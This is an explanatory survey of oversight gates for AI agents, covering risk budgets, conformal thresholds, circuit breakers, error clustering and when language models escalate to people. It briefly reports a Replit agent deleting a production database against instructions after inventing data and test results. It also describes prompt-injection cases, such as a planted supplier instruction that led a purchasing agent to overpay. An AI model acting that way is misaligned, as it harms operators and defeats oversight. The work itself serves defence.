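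A gate that uses a risk weight λ can judge unrelated actions one at a time, because their expected harms add up. Suppose each action gains 5 dollars and has a 0.1 percent chance of doing 2,000 dollars of damage. A hundred of them gain 500 dollars and have an expected harm of 200 dollars, so at λ = 1 the agent should take them all, even though there is a 9.5 percent chance that at least one does damage. The method fails when the organisation has set a limit for the whole task, or when one action changes the harm that another can do.

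### Harmless steps that combine

*From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, gives the example of a script that deletes backup files before updating the system. If the update fails, nobody can restore the system.

Suppose the update fails 5 percent of the time and each failure does 20,000 dollars of damage. With a backup, engineers can limit the damage to 1,000 dollars in nine failures out of ten. The expected harm of the update is 145 dollars with the backup and 1,000 dollars without it. Deleting the backup therefore adds 855 dollars of expected harm, although the deletion itself breaks nothing. A gate that estimates harm separately before each action will arrive at the 1,000 dollars when the agent proposes the update. It can still refer the update to a person, but the backup is already gone. To prevent the deletion, the gate needs information about what the agent plans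 to do next.

Data leaks can build up in the same way. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later e-mails the note outside the organisation. Each step may be allowed by itself, but together they leak private data.

A gate can keep a running summary of what the agent has done. The gate in *SafetyDrift* (2026) records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether anyone could still undo its actions. These make 60 possible combinations, and fixed rules assign each to one of five risk levels. Once the agent reaches the highest level, "violated", it cannot return to a lower one. The same e-mail can therefore count as riskier after the agent has read a password than before. But the summary doesn't record whether the e-mail contains the password,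 so a harmless e-mail can look as risky as one that reveals it. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a trained model to predict the effect of the next action, and scores both the action's immediate danger and the risk accumulated so far.

### Why a limit on steps can miss harm to the task

G-CARB sets a limit on how often a whole episode, meaning one run of a task from start to finish, does harm. Before each action, a simple program gives the proposal a risk score between 0 and 1. The gate lets the agent continue while the score is at or below a threshold θ. At the first higher score, it stops the agent and hands the task to a person or a sandbox. (Yu and colleagues write λ for this threshold, but it has nothing to do with the risk weight.)

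A separate ledger records harm across everything the agent did before it stopped. Its main version records 1 if any listed harm occurred, such as a leak or an unauthorised payment, and 0 otherwise. Harm stays in the ledger even if someone repairs it later.

Yu and colleagues prove that the rate of harmful actions can be low even when the rate of harmful episodes is high. Suppose every episode has 20 actions, and in 30 percent of episodes the last action leaks private data. In those episodes 5 percent of the actions are harmful, and in the others none are. A gate that allows up to 5 percent of actions to be harmful can therefore let every action run, and 30 percent of episodes will end in a leak. Adding harmless actions to each episode would lower the rate of harmful actions further, but just as many episodes would leak data.

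The proof concerns the share of actions that do harm. Limiting the probability of harm for each action does limit the total, as the hundred-action example showed, but the gate needs enough information to estimate that probability. Yu and colleagues also calculate what happens when it lacks this information. If an e-mail containing private data and a harmless one get the same scores throughout, the gate has to treat them alike. With leaks in 30 percent of episodes and a limit of 5 percent, it can let through at most one e-mail in six, so it must block at least five out of six harmless ones.

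### Setting the threshold from past episodes

Yu and colleagues choose θ by conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases to keep the average loss on a new case below a limit. The operator needs $n$ recorded episodes in which the agent ran without a gate, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the list of harms, the scoring program and the possible thresholds before looking at the results.
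2. For each threshold, replay every recorded episode up to the point where the gate would have stopped it.
3. Use the ledger to count the episodes in which harm occurred before that point.
4. Add one to the count, and divide by $n+1$.
5. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is no greater than the limit ε.

In symbols, with $L_i(\theta)$ as the ledger's loss for episode $i$, the operator chooses the highest θ that satisfies

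$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\theta)}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

Here is an invented example with 99 recorded episodes and a limit of 5 percent.

| Threshold θ | Episodes with harm before the gate stops them | Result of step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 10% |

The operator chooses 0.5. The added 1 stands for the next episode, which the method treats as harmful because its outcome is still unknown.

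We can see why this works by imagining that the operator already had the next episode as well, and chose the highest threshold at which no more than 5 of the 100 episodes did harm. Leaving out the new episode and counting it as harmful can only give the same threshold or a stricter one. If the new episode is equally likely to be any of the 100, its chance of being one of the harmful ones is at most 5 percent. The argument also requires that a higher threshold never reduces the loss, which is true because a higher threshold only lets the agent continue for longer, and the ledger never removes a harm.

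The added one also means that the operator needs a minimum number of recorded episodes. Even if none of them involved harm, the result is $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of 5 percent requires at least 19 episodes, a limit of 1 percent requires 99, and a limit of one harmful episode in 10,000 requires 9,999.

### What the guarantee assumes

The steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, but the episodes must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new version of the agent or a new kind of attack would break this assumption. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same method to complete runs of an agent and also requires only the runs, not the steps within them, to be exchangeable.

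The replay matches what would happen live only if the gate sends the agent nothing before stopping it. If the agent receives a warning or a request for another proposal, it may behave differently afterwards, and the recordings no longer show what it would do.

Even when the assumptions hold, the 5 percent is an average over possible sets of recordings and future episodes, so the rate in a particular month can be higher. The figure covers only the harms in the ledger, and the main version counts a small leak the same as a disastrous one. An organisation that cares how large the damage is could use a graded loss between 0 and 1, which the proof also covers.

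### How G-CARB performed

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. They recorded 984 episodes for each of two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They then randomly split the episodes into equal halves 200 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

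Unlike the simpler versions, G-CARB traces identifiers and copied text from earlier records to the proposed action, and gives the scoring program only the connected records. With the published weights, an external message connected to nothing private scores 0.37, and one that carries private data from an earlier record scores 0.99. If the agent has read an unrelated private record, a program that reads the entire history gives the harmless message 0.63, which makes it harder to tell apart from a leak.

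The table compares a limit on steps with a limit on whole episodes. Its last three columns show results for a gate that scored randomly selected earlier records, as many as G-CARB would have used. G-CARB's results were almost the same.

| Model and limit | Harmful episodes, no gate | Harmful episodes, limit on steps | Harmful episodes, limit on episodes | Episodes stopped | Tasks completed before any stop |
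|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

In three of the four cases, the limit on steps prevented no harmful episodes. The limit on episodes worked, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. The agent based on Qwen2.5 completed 43.6 percent of its tasks without a gate and fewer than half as many with a 5 percent limit. For Qwen3, the gate met the 5 percent limit by stopping almost everything.

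The gate stopped between five and six episodes for every harmful one it prevented, except for Qwen3 at the 10 percent limit, where it stopped about four. If each stop meant paging an engineer at a cost of 300 dollars, the 5 percent limit for Qwen2.5 would save money only if a harmful episode cost more than about 1,600 dollars. This estimate leaves out the delay and assumes that the engineer who takes over always prevents the harm. The method doesn't make this comparison because it includes neither the benefit of continuing nor the cost of a review.

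With G-CARB, Qwen2.5 completed about ten percentage points more of its tasks at the 5 percent limit than with a gate that scored the whole history. But a random selection of records did just as well, so the improvement came from showing the scoring program less of the history. The tests on AgentDojo give no evidence that tracing the connections helped.

Tracing did help in a test designed for it, with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless episodes. Every gate stopped all the leaks, but G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, while the gate with the full history stopped a third of them and the one with random records stopped two thirds. But the leaks in this test left traces that the program could match. When Yu and colleagues removed both the identifiers and the copied text, the gate missed every leak. An agent that paraphrased the certificate might go undetected in the same way.

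### Errors that come in clusters

The 9.5 percent figure is based on the assumption that an error in one action doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one error makes another more likely. In one of the paper's recordings, a coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although the program it had inspected contained that step.

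They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. A simple version is

$$\rho(t)=\rho_0+\sum_{t_i<t}k\,e^{-(t-t_i)/s}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the usual error rate, $t_i$ are the times of past errors, $k$ is the amount each one adds, and $s$ sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose an agent usually makes one error an hour, and each error adds 0.1 errors per minute, fading with $s$ = 3 minutes. The chance of an error in the next five minutes is normally 8 percent, but just after an error it is 28 percent. After a quarter of an hour without errors, it is back to about 8 percent.

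When errors cluster, the same average number of errors is concentrated in fewer tasks. If a task of a hundred actions produces 0.1 errors on average and the errors are independent, about 9.5 percent of tasks contain at least one. If errors always come in groups of five, only about 2 percent of tasks contain any, but each of those has at least five, and stopping after the first error prevents the other four in its group.

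Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors improve predictions in two sets of recordings. The first contains 163 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, with 161 errors. They fitted the model to 85 of these sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The second contains 950 benchmark runs, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions.

The model with a memory of past errors predicted errors better than a similar model without one, in both the coding sessions and the benchmark runs. For the coding sessions, its log-likelihood for the timing of errors was 10.0 higher (90 percent interval 3.0 to 17.6), which makes the observed timing of each of the 52 errors about a fifth more likely on average. For the benchmark runs, its log-likelihood was higher by 4.2 per thousand decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0).

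This is modest evidence. Only 23 of the 52 test errors followed another error in the same session, and the labels were provisional. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had already tried other versions of the model on the data. On an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the 95 percent interval for the gain included zero.

Better prediction also doesn't show that one error causes the next. A hard task could produce several errors independently, and the simpler model for the coding sessions accounts for the repository, the type of language model and the time since the start, but not for difficulty. An error is a reason to be careful in either case, but the cause affects what a person can achieve by checking. If the agent is building on a mistaken belief, correcting that belief may prevent the next error, but if the task is simply hard, correcting one error may do little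 to prevent others.

### A simulation of taking control back

The recordings don't show what effect supervision has, so Yan and colleagues assume one. In their simulation, a person in control chooses how carefully to check the work. Checking reduces the effect of past errors, and maximum effort removes it, but the usual error rate stays the same. A learning program decides how quickly to pass control between the person and the agent. It is rewarded for progress and penalized for variability, human work and handovers.

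| Policy | Score, agent starts in control | Score, person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Best approximation with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned, with memory of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without it | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | — |
| Person always in control | — | −96.0 |

Higher scores are better, and the scores have no unit. Switching control using a memory of recent errors scored higher than leaving either side in charge throughout. But the same memory didn't improve two other learning methods, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include how much the results would vary if the program were retrained.

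The best amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumed effect of past errors and the assumed fixed cost of human work. When the agent started in control, halving the effect of past errors reduced the person's share of the time from 46 percent to 1 percent, and raising it by half increased the share to 74 percent. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75 to 125 percent of its starting value reduced the share from 76 to 14 percent. An organisation would need its own measurements of both before using such a policy to plan staffing.

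### When errors spread through unreviewed actions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a simpler model of accumulating harm, mentioned earlier for its result that reviewing only some actions can be best. Let $a$ be the share of actions that run without review, $c$ the cost of one review, and $h$ the expected harm of one unreviewed action when errors don't spread. The number β measures how much the harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is

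$$T(a)=c(1-a)+ha(1+\beta a)$$

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second the harm from unreviewed actions. Setting the derivative, $-c+h+2\beta ha$, to zero gives the best share:

$$a^{*}=\frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

If $h$ is at least $c$, the agent should run no actions without review. If the formula gives more than 1, the agent should run all of them without review.

With β = 1.5, the book reports that the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 0.78 when the harm is "a third of review cost". That figure follows from $h=0.3c$, since 0.7 divided by 0.9 is 0.78, whereas an exact third gives 0.67. The best policy therefore reviews about a fifth of actions when $h=0.3c$ and a third when $h=c/3$, so even a small error in $h$ changes the workload considerably.

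It changes the total cost much less. With a 10-dollar review and $h$ = 3 dollars, reviewing everything costs 10 dollars per action, reviewing nothing costs 7.50, and the best mixture costs 7.28. Ignoring the spread of errors is the more expensive mistake, because an operator who assumed β = 0 would review nothing and expect to lose 3 dollars per action, but would actually lose 7.50.

The value of β is only illustrative, and the model also leaves out delay and assumes that reviewers catch everything.

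The book's example of spreading errors is a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains a planted instruction to ignore a rival, and the agent places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the company overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. If someone had checked one order in five at random, an average of four orders would have gone through before the first check. Even occasional reviews can prevent much of the harm if finding one bad order stops the rest.

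### From single steps to whole cases

An agent that can take most steps alone can still need a person at some point in most cases. *The Stochastic Gap* measures this with a company's purchasing records, which contain 251,734 cases averaging 6.3 recorded events each. Its gate sends a decision to a person when the situation is rare in the records, when it involves a lot of money, or when past cases continued from there in too many different ways. The last condition uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

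| Entropy allowed | Steps without a person | Whole cases without a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% |
| 2.0 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% |

If the gate's decisions were independent, a case of average length at the looser setting would have only about an 18 percent chance of never needing a person. The actual figure is much higher because steps that need a person tend to occur in the same cases. A few common situations can also affect most cases. In a later test on held-out cases, 33 situations that the looser setting newly allowed made up 13 percent of decisions, but 69 percent of cases included at least one.

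That test used a simulated agent, which always chose the most common next step from the earlier records. At the looser setting, 42.3 percent of cases stayed within the gate's limits throughout, but only 16.1 percent both stayed within the limits and matched every step the company had taken. Some mismatches may have been harmless, since there can be more than one reasonable next step. Still, the share of steps an agent takes on its own is a poor guide to how many cases it can finish correctly.

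Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one reduced interruptions from about three per case to 2.3, but the share of cases in which every unreviewed step matched the records also fell, from 55.6 to 49.6 percent.

### Risk budgets for a task

A gate can give each task a risk budget, which limits the total chance of harm from the agent's actions. Suppose the budget is 1 percent and the agent's earlier actions have used 0.7 percentage points. An action with a 0.4 percent chance of harm would exceed the budget, so the gate sends it to a person for approval. If that person catches 80 percent of harmful actions, the approved action uses only 0.08 points, and the task can continue.

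*RATION* (2026) sets such limits separately for each task, using the user's request and records of similar tasks, and tracks the risk as the agent works. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares the estimated risk of severe outcomes with the remaining risk budget before every step. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent has to propose another. After a set number of failed attempts, such as three, the system gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

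Retries can weaken the gate. Suppose it mistakenly passes one dangerous proposal in ten. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes four dangerous proposals, the original and three retries, has a 34 percent chance of getting one through. Counting each refusal against the budget would reduce this risk.

Stopping a task halfway can also do harm. If the agent has switched off the old servers but not yet started the new ones, stopping leaves customers with no service. Before the agent takes a step it can't undo, the gate should estimate the total risk of all the remaining steps and ask a person if that risk exceeds what is left of the budget.

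### Circuit breakers and quiet periods

A circuit breaker stops an agent after repeated failures, whatever the gate's estimate for the next action. This helps because a failure is often evidence that the estimate was wrong. If failures were pure chance, one failure would be no reason to stop. In the earlier example with 200 faults, a restart always cleared a stuck process but not always a database fault, so one failed restart shows that the fault is in the database. At λ = 1 the agent should ask a person about database faults, so the breaker should stop it after a single failure.

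The breaker should also respond to warning signs other than failed commands. Yan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier invented data and test results, which a breaker that counted only error messages could have missed. A breaker can't help if the first error is disastrous, so irreversible actions still need their own rules.

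Once a breaker has stopped the agent, someone has to decide when to let it work alone again. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, the person checks less and hands control back more readily as time passes without errors. With the invented error rates above, 95 percent of the added risk is gone after nine minutes. Restoring autonomy should require a stricter condition than keeping it, because each handover takes time and control could otherwise pass back and forth.

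Errors per minute can be a poor measure, since an idle agent makes no errors. It is safer to measure errors per action, and to count every proposal the reviewer refuses as an error even though it did no damage. Otherwise the agent looks ready to work alone when a careful reviewer is catching its errors.

A quiet period may show only that a cluster of errors has ended, not that anyone has fixed its cause. If a new software release made the agent's usual repair unreliable, the errors will return with the next fault. After 30 sound proposals in a row, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 10 percent. To be equally confident that it is no higher than 1 percent, the operator would need about 300.

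## When the language model itself decides whether to ask

The gates described so far are separate from the agent, but an agent can also decide for itself when to ask. Claude Code, for example, has a tool for asking the user questions, and the language model chooses when to use it. To choose well, the model has to estimate its chance of being right, weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of a review, and act on the result. It can make errors at any of these steps.

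### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model then saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

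Most prompts included an accuracy signal from a simple statistical model, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. This let DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju see how the decision to escalate changed with the stated accuracy, regardless of the language model's estimate of its own ability. For each language model, they fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and found the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

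| Model | Accuracy at which it switches from asking to acting | Cost of a mistake that would justify this, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

The last column follows from the two-option threshold. A value above 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its prediction were certain to be right.

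A model's size did not predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a company replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, its system would start treating a mistake as eleven times as costly as a review instead of twice as costly, without anyone having decided on that change. The thresholds are also rough, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

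### How accurate the models think they are

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For example, if a model escalated 30 percent of loans without the signal, and also escalated 30 percent when the signal gave an accuracy of 85 percent, they took 85 percent as the model's estimate. They did this for 304 pairs of a model and a condition, such as applicants in one range of credit scores. In 201 pairs, or 66 percent, the model overestimated its accuracy.

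GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but the average hid large errors. The model underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on Wikipedia comments. A gate that used these estimates to decide when to ask would send too many loans to a person and too few comments.

This method infers a model's belief from its behaviour, so a model that escalates less without the signal for a reason other than its belief will look overconfident. But asking models directly gives similar results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second copy of the same model how likely the result was to be correct.

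| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every Llama, GPT and Claude model it tested overestimated its ability on short coding tasks. Most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would solve.

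### Teaching a model to weigh the costs

Stating the costs can help a model decide whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75 percent the best threshold. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the signal was below this threshold and acted when it was above.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B, correct choices | GPT-5-mini, correct choices |
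|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen3.5-9B much. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and stating the cost had little effect unless the model could reason about it.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, did better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of one review. The trained model made the right choice every time, except in one rewording of the hotel test, where it scored 98.3 percent. It also scored 100 percent on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general procedure.

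Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84 percent. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent.

Even 84 percent overstates how good the model's judgement is. The test used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, which give thresholds of 50, 75, 87.5, 90, 95 and 98 percent. With any figure between 75 and 85 percent, the model would act at the two lowest ratios and escalate at the other four, so a model that answered "80 percent" every time would make the same choices. The invented figure matters most at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is close to the model's real accuracy, and there the model chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

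Fine-tuning therefore taught the model a calculation that a few lines of ordinary software can do without error. The model still estimated its own accuracy poorly, and such software cannot make that estimate for it.

### Results on newer models

Newer models have the same difficulty applying what they know. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, covered below, models hardly changed how often they declined to answer as the penalty for a mistake rose. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, let GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 pay for safety evidence before deciding whether to deploy a system. All four paid more often when the possible harm was severe and less often when the evidence was expensive. But raising the stated probability of a problem from 10 to 70 percent, which multiplies the expected harm by seven, changed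 how often they checked by at most 21 percentage points. This weak response may be partly sensible, since at 70 percent it can be better to reject the system without checking. Still, the models' explanations were full of expected-value reasoning, so an explanation that sounds right is weak evidence that the model weighed the probabilities.

*DelegationBench* tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on judging a proposed action and on carrying out a task with tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when they carried out the task, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The tool version didn't show the models the proposed action, so some may have found a different one that needed no permission. Changing only the form of the question shifted how often a model chose to act by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

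Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human labels more often than any other model in the test, yet in all twelve pairs of cases that differed only in the stakes, it acted equally often in both cases. In the gate's terms, its decisions left out the size of the harm. The three models that *DelegationBench* tested with a written policy were much better at following a rule than at supplying one. When the policy determined the answer, they were right at least 97 percent of the time.

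A model that decides for itself whether to ask also applies its own attitude to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 percent of a gamble's expected value to avoid uncertainty when the stakes were low, and about 15 percent when they were 10 million dollars. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8 percent. An operator who tested such a model on small repairs would learn little about how much weight it gives to risk in large ones.

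Models have improved much more at noticing that they lack a fact. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed necessary details from programming and database tasks and let agents ask for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks with full information and 39.3 percent when it had to find the gaps itself. On both kinds of task together, the best result Scale Labs listed in June 2026 was about 28 percent, by Claude Opus 4.7. By October, its leaderboard had GPT-6 Astra at 65 percent and Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80 percent. But these tasks test whether an agent asks for missing facts. An agent that does this well can still go ahead with a risky restart when it has all the facts.

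### What training does to the threshold

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. The training improved its questions and its results, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

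Under these rewards, the points for single questions alone make asking worthwhile whenever the question has more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant, and the final reward lowers that threshold further. An organisation that uses the trained model inherits this trade-off, even if its engineers' time is worth much more than the rewards assume.

Training can also replace one error with its opposite. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that controls robots, tests whether a model correctly chooses between recovering by itself and calling a person. Training a small model on the task stopped it from keeping control when it needed help, but raised the share of recoverable cases it handed over too early from 7.1 to 55.6 percent. Models not trained on the task also differ widely. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover alone in 84.9 percent of the cases that needed a person. Claude Opus 5.5 largely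 avoided this mistake but handed over 22.2 percent of recoverable cases.

### Shaikh's rule for handing over midway

An agent's chance of success becomes clearer as it works, so it can decide when to ask as well as whether to ask. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for when a small model should hand its task to a stronger one partway through. The same reasoning would apply to handing the task to a person, but at a higher cost.

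At each step $t$, the small model has a probability $p_t$ of finishing correctly, given the signals so far. A typical signal is how uncertain it was about the next word. In the notation used earlier for learning to defer, $m$ is the probability that the stronger model is right, $c$ the cost of handing over and $w$ the cost of a wrong answer. Each further step by the small model costs $k$, and a full answer takes $T$ steps. Handing over now costs $c+(1-m)w$ on average, and finishing alone costs $(T-t)k+(1-p_t)w$. The small model should therefore hand over if

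$$p_t<m-\frac{c}{w}+\frac{(T-t)\,k}{w}$$

This threshold is the one for learning to defer, plus a term for the cost of the remaining work. With the values in Shaikh's simulation ($m=0.9$, $c=0.15$, $w=1$, $k=0.002$ and 40 steps), it falls from 0.83 after the first step to 0.75 at the end.

The rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, but leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. Suppose one step remains and $p_t$ is 0.7. The expected loss is 0.25 for handing over and about 0.30 for finishing alone, so under the rule the small model hands over. But suppose the last signal will move the probability to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. At 0.9 the small model should finish, with an expected loss of 0.10, and at 0.5 it should hand over, with a loss of 0.25. The average is 0.175, and adding 0.002 for the step brings the expected loss from waiting to 0.177,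 compared with 0.25 for handing over now. As with any other check, the step is wasted if its result can't change the decision.

To include the value of waiting, Shaikh works backwards from the last step and calculates the best threshold for each one. The simulation compares the results. (Total cost here is the cost of computing plus the cost of errors.)

| Rule | Correct answers | Total cost per task |
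|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.479 |
| Always the stronger model | 90.1% | 0.249 |
| Simple rule above | 93.4% | 0.195 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.153 |
| Best threshold for each step | 96.0% | 0.151 |

The simple rule hands over 68 percent of tasks, most of them after a single step, while the best schedule hands over 40 percent. Because steps are so cheap, the best threshold stays below 0.1 until the final step and then jumps to 0.75. Almost all of the gain is available from a well-chosen constant threshold. (The combined system beats the stronger model only because Shaikh assumes that the stronger model is equally good at every task.)

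When the penalty for each step is ten times as large, the best policy is to hand over almost immediately. A live outage is closer to this case, because each minute the agent spends gathering evidence about itself is another minute of failed payments.

### Why miscalibration limits the rule

In practice the small model has only an estimate $\hat p_t$ of its chance of success. Shaikh proves that, for the simple rule,

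$$\text{excess cost}\;\le\;w\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|p_t-\hat p_t\bigr|$$

An error in the estimate causes a loss only if the true probability and the estimate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then one percent of $w$ for each percentage point between the true probability and the threshold, a distance smaller than the error itself.

The bound does not quite establish Shaikh's conclusion that better calibration is worth more than a cleverer decision rule. In this form, it applies only to the simple rule that sets the threshold where finishing and handing over cost the same, and that rule did relatively badly in the simulation. A better rule cut the total cost by more than a fifth with the same signals.

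The simulation does show how harmful confident mistakes are. Shaikh made up to 30 percent of the failing tasks produce the signals of successful ones. The small model then asked for help on 37 percent of tasks instead of 47, although it needed more help, and accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent.

### The test with two Qwen models

Shaikh then tried the approach on 257 short Python problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as the small model and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the stronger one. The small model solved 62.3 percent and the stronger one 80.9 percent. The stronger model solved 54 of the 97 problems that the small one failed, so even handing over exactly those 97 would have raised the total to only 83.3 percent.

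Shaikh had published three predictions before the test.

- Handing over midway should beat other ways of choosing a model at equal cost. It did beat finishing the small model's answer first and then deciding, reaching about 75 percent accuracy with 30 percent fewer generated words and word fragments. Shaikh did not run the planned comparison with a program that chooses the model before any work starts.
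- The estimate should become more informative as the work proceeds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its ability to separate successes from failures rose from 0.51 to 0.76.
- The advantage should shrink as calibration gets worse. Shaikh did not test this on real models, so it remains unconfirmed rather than refuted.

The test is also narrower than the theory. It used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence on the value of waiting. It covered only one set of problems and one pair of models. Shaikh reports that handing over midway took about as much computing as using the small model alone, but this counts the larger model's output as no more expensive than the smaller one's. At realistic prices, handing over would cost more than using the small model alone.

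### Self-judgement or an outside gate

The best argument for letting the agent judge is that it has more information about the task. Trinh and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4.6, which found 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. Similarly, an outside gate that receives only "restart the checkout service" can't take into account that the agent looked for a recent backup and didn't find one.

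But the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested did not predict their own success better when they knew more. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although the differences were within sampling error. Partway through, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident, by about the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail.

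An outside gate is easier to audit because its threshold is a number that someone chose and recorded, and rewording the request doesn't change it. A gate can also correct the agent's estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when they asked the model to look for bugs first. The adjustment makes the estimates right on average but no more informative. If an agent is equally confident about its good and bad repairs, every corrected estimate will be close to 35 percent, and the gate can't use the estimates to choose which repairs to send to a person.

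The most direct comparison keeps the model's estimate and changes only whether the model or an outside rule applies the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) took the confidence that models stated and applied the best threshold for each penalty. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), this improved on the models' own decisions, so the models' estimates were more useful than the choices they made with them. However, the same paper reports that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and that at high penalties these models did better than an outside threshold. An organisation with stable costs could train its threshold into the model, but it would have to retrain the model if those costs changed.

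Shaikh's design combines the two arrangements. The estimate comes from the model's own work, but a separate program calibrates it and applies the threshold, so a change in costs requires only a new calculation. The design doesn't depend on what the model says about itself, but it does need the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which many commercial services don't provide.

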